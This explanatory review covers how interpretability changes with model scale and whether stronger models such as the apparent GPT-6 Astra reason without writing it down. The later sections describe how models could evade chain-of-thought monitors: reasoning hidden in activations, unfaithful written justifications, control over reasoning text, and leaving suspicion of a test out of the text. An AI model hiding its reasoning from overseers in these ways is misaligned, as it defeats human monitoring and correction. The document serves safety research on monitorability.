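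Suppose people can name 90% of the neurons in both the smallest and the largest Gemma model. A typical token then involves 1,400 unnamed neurons in the small model and 28,600 in the large one. To reduce the large model's number to 1,400, they would have to name 99.5% of its neurons. So even if Cammarata is right that neurons stay equally readable at every size, fully explaining one prediction can still become much harder as models grow.

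Some neurons are also easier to explain than others. Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis reported in 2023 that larger language models have more dead neurons, which never activate, and more neurons that detect particular tokens. Dead neurons need no explanation, and token detectors need only a short one. However, small models had groups of neurons that marked ranges of positions in the text, whereas larger models tracked position less explicitly.

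### One attention head or a hundred

Concentration could also depend more on a network's design than on its size. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, which use a different kind of attention. An attention head picks out earlier tokens and copies information from them. In standard attention, which Pythia uses, each head has its own way of labelling tokens (its keys) and of extracting information from them (its values). In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several heads share keys and values to save memory.

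Venkatesh tested three skills. The models had to work out which of two people named in a sentence receives something from the other, continue a pattern in random tokens, and complete facts. He then removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance. The table lists the number of removals for each model, from smallest to largest:

| Skill | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
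|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a pattern | couldn't do it, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Completing facts | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The gap between the families is much larger than any trend with size. (The smallest Qwen model needed eight removals for facts according to the paper's text, which contradicts the table.) The facts in this table are those that every model in the family got right. When Venkatesh instead used all the facts that each model got right, the number for the largest Pythia fell from 93 to 4, so the choice of facts affected that model's result more than anything else he varied.

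Shared keys and values could concentrate a circuit, but the experiment doesn't establish that they did. Venkatesh points out that the model families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. The removals also differed in size. In the middle Qwen model, the 12 heads in each layer share two sets of keys and values, so disabling one set affects six heads, while each removal in Pythia affects only one.

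The location of the Qwen circuits is also a problem. In the two larger models, the critical head for both facts and recipients was in the first layer. Every later layer builds on that one, so removing part of it might damage the model's processing of any text. Venkatesh removed heads from other places as a control and the models did no worse, which shows that not every removal is harmful. To rule this out for the critical head, he would also need to show that removing it leaves unrelated skills intact.

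A circuit that breaks when one part is removed may still be hard to understand. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make Llama 3.1 8B get a fact wrong, although that model also uses grouped-query attention. Both results can be true if the information passes through a bottleneck and many neurons then supply the answer. Finding the bottleneck would help someone who wants to disable a skill, but someone who wants to know how the model recalls facts would still have to interpret the neurons.

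### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Larger models seem harder to read with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The 2024 OpenAI study that trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 also compared models of different sizes from the same family. With the same number of active latents, SAEs for larger models needed more total latents to reach the same reconstruction error. The error fell predictably as the total grew, so researchers could estimate how many latents they would need, but they would also need enough compute to train an SAE of that size.

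We can't tell from this how many more concepts the larger models have. Their activations usually contain more numbers, which may take more latents to rebuild even if the concepts are the same. Holding the number of active latents fixed could also distort the list for a model that uses more concepts at once, as too strict a limit did for the text-embedding models.

The evidence on whether the latents are stable is even less clear. When the SAEs were trained a second time, a smaller share of latents reappeared for Llama 3 8B than for the much smaller Pythia 160M. But the Llama SAEs had about four times as many latents, so we can't tell whether the size of the model or the number of latents lowered the share.

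The cost of labelling grows roughly in proportion to the number of units. At Zimmermann's rate of about $3.60 per unit, having people test every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would cost nearly $5 million. AI labellers have removed most of that expense. Connections are a bigger problem, because a network with 36 times as many neurons has about 1,300 times as many possible pairs. Most of those pairs won't matter, but researchers still have to identify the ones that do.

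### Does superposition get worse?

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a common expectation that superposition will get worse as larger models pack more features into the same space. This is a conjecture, since nobody has counted the concepts in models of different sizes. Larger models also normally have wider residual streams, so the space grows too. Zimmermann's team started from the opposite guess, that larger models could give more concepts their own units.

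A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each concept has a random direction of length 1 in a stream with $d$ dimensions, and $k$ other concepts are active at full strength. When a later layer reads one concept with a dot product, the typical error from the others is

$$\text{error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

With 40 active concepts and 4,000 dimensions, the error is 0.1. If a larger model doubles both numbers, the error stays at 0.1. If it doubles the dimensions but activates 160 concepts at once, the error rises to 0.14. If it still activates only 40, the error falls to 0.07. The error doesn't depend on the total number of stored concepts, although storing more concepts gives more chances for an inactive one to look active by accident.

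Trained directions aren't random, and networks can arrange them to reduce the errors that matter most. Still, to show that superposition gets worse with size, researchers would need evidence that the number of concepts active at once grows faster than the width of the residual stream. The neuron counts suggest that larger models do more on each token, but neurons aren't concepts, and the counts are totals across all layers.

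### Training a network with few connections

All this evidence comes from networks that were not trained to be readable. Researchers can also train networks to be readable and measure how much worse they perform.

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. They forced most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Many of their neurons matched recognisable concepts, and the connections between them were simple enough to follow.

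For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits easier to read but the predictions worse. Making the model larger eased this trade-off, so in this case size helped. But the researchers estimated that models trained this way need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability. They also hadn't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while current models have billions.

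### A model that has to go through named concepts

Steerling-8B, from the start-up Guide Labs, is much larger and gives up less performance, but it makes a smaller part of the model readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. The team first built a library of over 33,000 concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. They then placed a concept module between the transformer and the final step that chooses words. The module splits the last activation into three parts:

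$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a combination of concepts from the library, $\hat{u}$ is a combination of other concepts that the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The final step is linear, so each possible word's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts. The model is trained to predict text, recognise the labelled concepts, keep the remainder small and avoid storing the same information in both $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$.

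One of the team's measures is the share of a prediction that goes through concepts. If the library's concepts add 3 to a word's score, the discovered ones subtract 2 and the remainder adds 0.7, the share is

$$\frac{3 + 2}{3 + 2 + 0.7} \approx 0.88$$

That is about average for Steerling. But the library's concepts account for only 53% of the total in this example. The rest of the 88% comes from discovered concepts, which start out without human labels. The model has three discovered concepts for every labelled one.

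The module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. It would make up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, because the library stays the same size as the rest of the network grows. Training took about three weeks on 320 chips. Steerling's average benchmark score was within roughly 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The team also tried training without the remainder, so that every prediction had to go through concepts, but they kept the remainder because the model was much less capable without it.

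To measure how much the module worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it on the same data, across a thousandfold range of compute. Comparisons with other developers' models can't isolate this effect, because data and training methods also differ. The researchers conclude that the effect is small and stays fixed as scale increases. But their fits are very uncertain. In one, the 90% interval for the loss that the Steerling design would approach with unlimited compute runs from about 0.14 to 2.47. Training an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module would measure the effect directly.

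### Forecasting readability

The same runs are the most systematic measurements so far of how readability changes with size, at least for models of this kind. All four of the team's measures improved with compute. The researchers then separated the effect of more parameters, $P$, from that of more training tokens, $D$:

$$m = e \pm \left(\frac{a}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is a readability measure, $e$ is the value it approaches at very large scale, and the other letters are fitted constants. Larger models were better at recognising the labelled concepts and at keeping them separate from the discovered ones. More data mainly improved the match between a concept's label and the words the concept made more likely. Developers usually increase model size and data together, so comparing released models would mix the two effects.

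The team used the smaller models to forecast three of the measures for Steerling as follows (the fourth, recognising labelled concepts, matched its forecast):

| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prediction through concepts | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between labels and words (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Overlap of labelled and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

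Guide Labs's statement that the overlap was better than predicted is true of the forecast from compute alone. Steerling's overlap was much higher, and therefore worse, than the forecast from parameters and tokens, which fitted the smaller models better. The direction of the trend is fairly well supported, but both forecasts for this measure were poor.

Guide Labs is promoting its own way of building models, and its researchers chose both the measures and the comparisons. More fundamentally, the measures cover only the concept module. A reader can see that "legal contracts" contributed to a word, but the transformer underneath, which determined that the concept applied, is still an ordinary network with billions of parameters. Steerling's results therefore don't show whether the transformer gets harder to read as it grows.

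### A curve that falls and then rises

According to an older conjecture, readability falls, rises and then falls again as models get stronger. Chris Olah drew this as a curve for a talk in about 2017, and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published it under the name evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they can't yet express the right concepts and rely on messy combinations of rules. Still stronger ones learn the concepts people use and become readable again, until they go beyond human ability and their concepts become unfamiliar.

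Olah later gave examples in the discussion of *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. A network without a hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand, but adding one hidden layer makes it very hard. AlexNet, a larger image classifier from 2012, is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He called these unsystematic observations and advised people not to take the graph too seriously.

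He also offered other explanations. One was that small datasets encourage a network to memorise details, which are rare enough to be ideal for superposition. In that case the later networks were easier to read mainly because their training data was harder to memorise, not because they were stronger. Another was that the pattern might be peculiar to images. Neel Nanda, who thinks the curve is wrong for language models, pointed out that tiny transformers are fairly easy to read and large ones are harder. One participant suggested that text suits tidy rules because it comes in separate units, whereas an image network needs many parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful.

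Another participant suggested plotting the total amount of capability that people can explain, instead of the share. Researchers can explain nearly everything a tiny model does, but it does very little. They might explain a much smaller share of a large model and still understand more in total. But the unexplained part is what matters to someone deciding whether the large model is safe to use, and that part could be growing at the same time.

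The newer image studies don't show the curve. Zimmermann's team found that stronger models were no more readable, and Cammarata found no dip in readability in smaller ones. But neither tested the very simple networks where readability is supposed to fall, so they don't refute the curve.

### Measuring one family

To settle the question, researchers would need to train models that differ only in size. They could use one design and the same text in the same order, at perhaps six sizes from 100 million to 30 billion parameters. A second set with the other type of attention would test Venkatesh's explanation. They should compare the models both after the same amount of training and at the same loss, since size and data seem to affect different aspects of readability.

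Researchers could then take all five measurements on every model. People or AI systems would describe randomly chosen neurons without knowing which model they came from, and the descriptions would have to predict weak activations as well as strong ones. The allowed rise in loss would be the same absolute amount for every model. The circuit measurements should use tasks that even the smallest model does well, and each removal should disable a similar amount of the network.

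Finally, each model would get the same amount of study, such as a fixed number of hours in which the same AI agents try to explain and predict its behaviour. If the agents explained 60% of the smallest model's behaviour on the shared tasks but only 20% of the largest model's, larger networks would be harder to read even when they do the same job. If the agents did equally well for all the models on the shared tasks and failed only on tasks that the larger models alone could do, the difficulty would come from what those models had learned, and a small model that learned the same things might be just as hard to read.

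## Do more capable models reason more without writing it down?

The chain of thought, the text a language model writes before it answers, has been the easiest way to see what a model is doing, because anyone can read it, while most other methods need special tools. Tests from late 2026 show that the strongest models can now solve much harder problems without a chain of thought. The tests don't show how much reasoning these models leave unwritten in ordinary use, or whether anyone could read that reasoning in the activations.

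### Why models write out their steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a step that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer. If a model has 40 layers and needs two to follow each link in a chain of facts, it can follow at most 20 links before it produces a token. Attention can carry an intermediate result to later positions in the text, but only into higher layers, so it doesn't raise this limit. If the model writes the result down, the new token enters at the first layer, and all 40 layers are available for the next links. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares this to jotting down your working in a hard maths problem.

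A written token is easy to inspect partly because it holds so little information. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token carries at most 17 bits. The residual stream at the same position has 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits if each number takes 16. When a problem needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to pass some of its reasoning through written tokens, which carry far less information than the residual stream.

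Developers monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how much a reader of the text can find out about what the model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this kind of monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile.

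*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists several ways that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail. A model may reason in its activations without writing it down. It may write in a form people can't follow. It may also reach an answer one way and give a different justification, which makes the text unfaithful, not just incomplete. Opus 4.6's text was incomplete when it ignored the rigged calculator and gave the right answer without comment. Models are also increasingly able to shape what their written reasoning shows, which OpenAI had found them surprisingly bad at in March 2026.

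### Problems with no working allowed

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by giving a model problems that take several steps, requiring it to answer immediately, and seeing how hard the problems can get before it fails. They often measure difficulty by how long a skilled person would need. The 50% time horizon is the human solving time at which the model gets half the problems right, after correcting for lucky guesses.

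The LessWrong post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applies this method to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The researchers used 37 benchmarks. For the 31 with short answers, they told Astra to give its final answer as the very first token, with no planning or checking, and they confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Here are some of the scores, with those of the earlier GPT-5.5:

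| Task, with no working | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract grid puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The lookups are the clearest test of reasoning that a model doesn't write down, because each lookup needs the result of the one before. Astra made no mistakes even with ten in a row. The science scores are harder to interpret, since a model that remembers more facts would also score higher.

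The researchers then fitted a curve to the results. In slightly simplified form, it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

where $p$ is the corrected success rate on problems that take a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $s$ is the steepness. For Astra, their main fit to the short-answer tasks gives $h = 18.7$ minutes and $s = 0.55$. The curve is quite flat. It predicts 80% success on problems of about a minute and a half, and still 26% on problems of two hours.

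The 18.7-minute estimate depends on ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems of 2 to 96 hours, all of which the researchers assumed Astra would fail. They added these because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the real benchmarks, which left too few failures to show where its ability ran out. Without the imaginary benchmarks, the estimate is 150 minutes. With them, the 95% interval is 8 minutes to 1 hour, and the researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The 80% horizon barely depends on the assumption, moving only from 1 minute to 1.5.

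For GPT-5.5, the 50% horizon was 3 minutes, with an interval from under 1 minute to 62 minutes. The intervals for the two models overlap completely, so the size of the jump is very uncertain. The direction is clearer, because Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Astra had a new system prompt designed to get immediate answers, which may account for some of the improvement. The same group had used data up to April 2026 to predict that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

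The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar jump using only maths problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, reports that Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI had tested managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. In the LessWrong data, competition maths alone, without any imaginary benchmarks, gives Astra a horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes, so the two studies agree fairly well on maths.

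The times in both results describe how hard the problems are for people, so they don't mean that Astra thinks silently for 40 minutes. Some problems take people a long time for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as slow arithmetic. The times also vary a lot by task. Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles and about half an hour on linguistics problems.

### Counting to 500

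A small experiment in the same post shows that text can help a model even when it gives a reader no information. The researchers added the numbers 1 to 500 to the end of each competition maths problem and again allowed no written working. Astra's corrected score rose by about 12 points, from 77%.

The numbers contain no information about the problem, and because they were part of the prompt, they didn't let the model feed results back to the bottom layer. But each number gives the model another position at which to compute, so it can do more in parallel. This extra computation doesn't appear in the text, which shows only the problem, the numbers and a correct answer. The benefit was much smaller on science questions, at about 4 points.

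### Better prediction and more steps per token

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how pretraining, network design, reinforcement learning and training on model-written data affect what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after this stage were better at unwritten reasoning, and that some changes in network design also helped.

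Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

One plausible reason for the link is that text often gives a result without the working. To predict what follows "the twelfth prime number is", a model has to recall or work out 37 before it writes anything. Training on such sentences rewards a model for doing the steps internally, so a model that predicts text better should, on average, do more of them.

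If that is right, the trend will be hard to avoid, because lowering perplexity is the whole aim of pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link and asks all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models. That would be useful, but a correlation across released models can't separate the effect of better prediction from that of greater depth, since newer models may have both. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing models with the same perplexity but different numbers of layers.

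The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. A 40-layer model that ran all its layers twice could perform 80 layers' worth of successive steps with no extra parameters. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the report. Hashim reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If he's right, Astra still has to write out long chains of reasoning. But depth limits only how many dependent steps a model can take before producing a token, not how much it can do in parallel or accomplish in each step.

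### Can do and does do

All these tests forbid models from writing out their reasoning, so they measure what models can do without writing. A model that can solve a 20-minute problem in its activations might still write out every step when allowed to. Wang and colleagues accept this and call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their text as they improve.

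OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which comes closer to ordinary use, reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's monitorability was significantly lower across most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Unwritten reasoning and greater control over the text may each explain part of the drop, but the comparison doesn't separate them. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, which makes it more likely that any missing reasoning stays in the activations.

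Anthropic has also raised this concern about its Mythos-class models, the most powerful it makes, according to Davies and Bearman. Google DeepMind describes the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but still finds the model's reasoning legible and informative. No company has confirmed releasing a leading model that replaces written reasoning altogether.

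How much the trend matters depends on how long the worrying thoughts are. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that even four minutes' worth of hidden planning is plenty for a model to form a harmful intention. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough for ambitious long-term plans if companies are moderately competent, but still found the trend extremely concerning. Both may be right. If a model's longest tasks grow as fast as its unwritten reasoning, it will still have to write out most of its work on them. But noticing that a situation looks like a test takes only a moment, so a model could leave that out of the text.

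### Can training reverse it?

The trend may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. Their measure is mutual information:

$$I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output $Y$, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought $C$. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. The mutual information is 1 bit if the reasoning always makes the answer clear, and 0 if the reasoning is the same whichever answer follows.

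The researchers tried this on three models whose written reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it, and all three became easier to monitor. In models with undamaged reasoning, predictions of unsafe responses became more accurate, both from reading the text and from probes on the activations.

This is encouraging, but text can predict an answer without explaining it. A chain of thought that contained only "I will say yes" would score a full bit. So the method could make a model's text better at predicting its behavior while much of the reasoning stayed unwritten.

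### What the activations may still show

Reasoning that a model doesn't write down still happens in its activations, which researchers can record in full. They have already interpreted some of it, including the unwritten "Texas" step in the Dallas question and, with natural language autoencoders, a model's unstated suspicions that it was being tested. The late-2026 results therefore show that models' written text is revealing less of their reasoning, but they don't show that models are becoming opaque to every method.

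Other ways of studying a model's reasoning may not make up for the lack of a written record. The Dallas question takes only two steps, and nobody has published a comparable analysis of a model solving a 40-minute maths problem without written steps. Looping could add another difficulty, because a probe fitted to a layer's first pass might not work on its second.

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a typical monitor is one AI agent that reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them, so the monitor has less to review when the other agent writes less down. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but 凤凰网 reports that AISI sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,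 the technical report behind that assessment, that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected. OpenAI wants ways to audit models that go beyond reading their text, and Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities partly out of a wish for such methods.

### Reading the same steps in two ways

Researchers could find out whether reading a model's activations makes up for what its text leaves out by testing both on several generations of models from one developer. They would need problems with two routes to the same answer, such as two different chains of lookups. One reader would see only what the model wrote, and another only its activations. Each would say which route the model took and name the intermediate results. A third reader would see only the question, to show how much can be guessed.

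To check the answers, the researchers would change an intermediate result in the activations, as in the Dallas experiments, and see whether the final answer changed to match. Each model would solve the problems once without writing any working and once writing freely. The second run would show how much of their reasoning models leave out without being told to.

Suppose the text reader identified 80% of the steps for the oldest model and 40% for the newest, while the question-only reader stayed at 20%. If the activation reader rose from 40% to 75% over the same generations, people could still identify most of the newest model's steps, but they would need a method that takes more work than reading its text. If the activation reader fell from 40% to 25%, barely better than guessing from the question, the newest model would be harder to understand from both its text and its activations.
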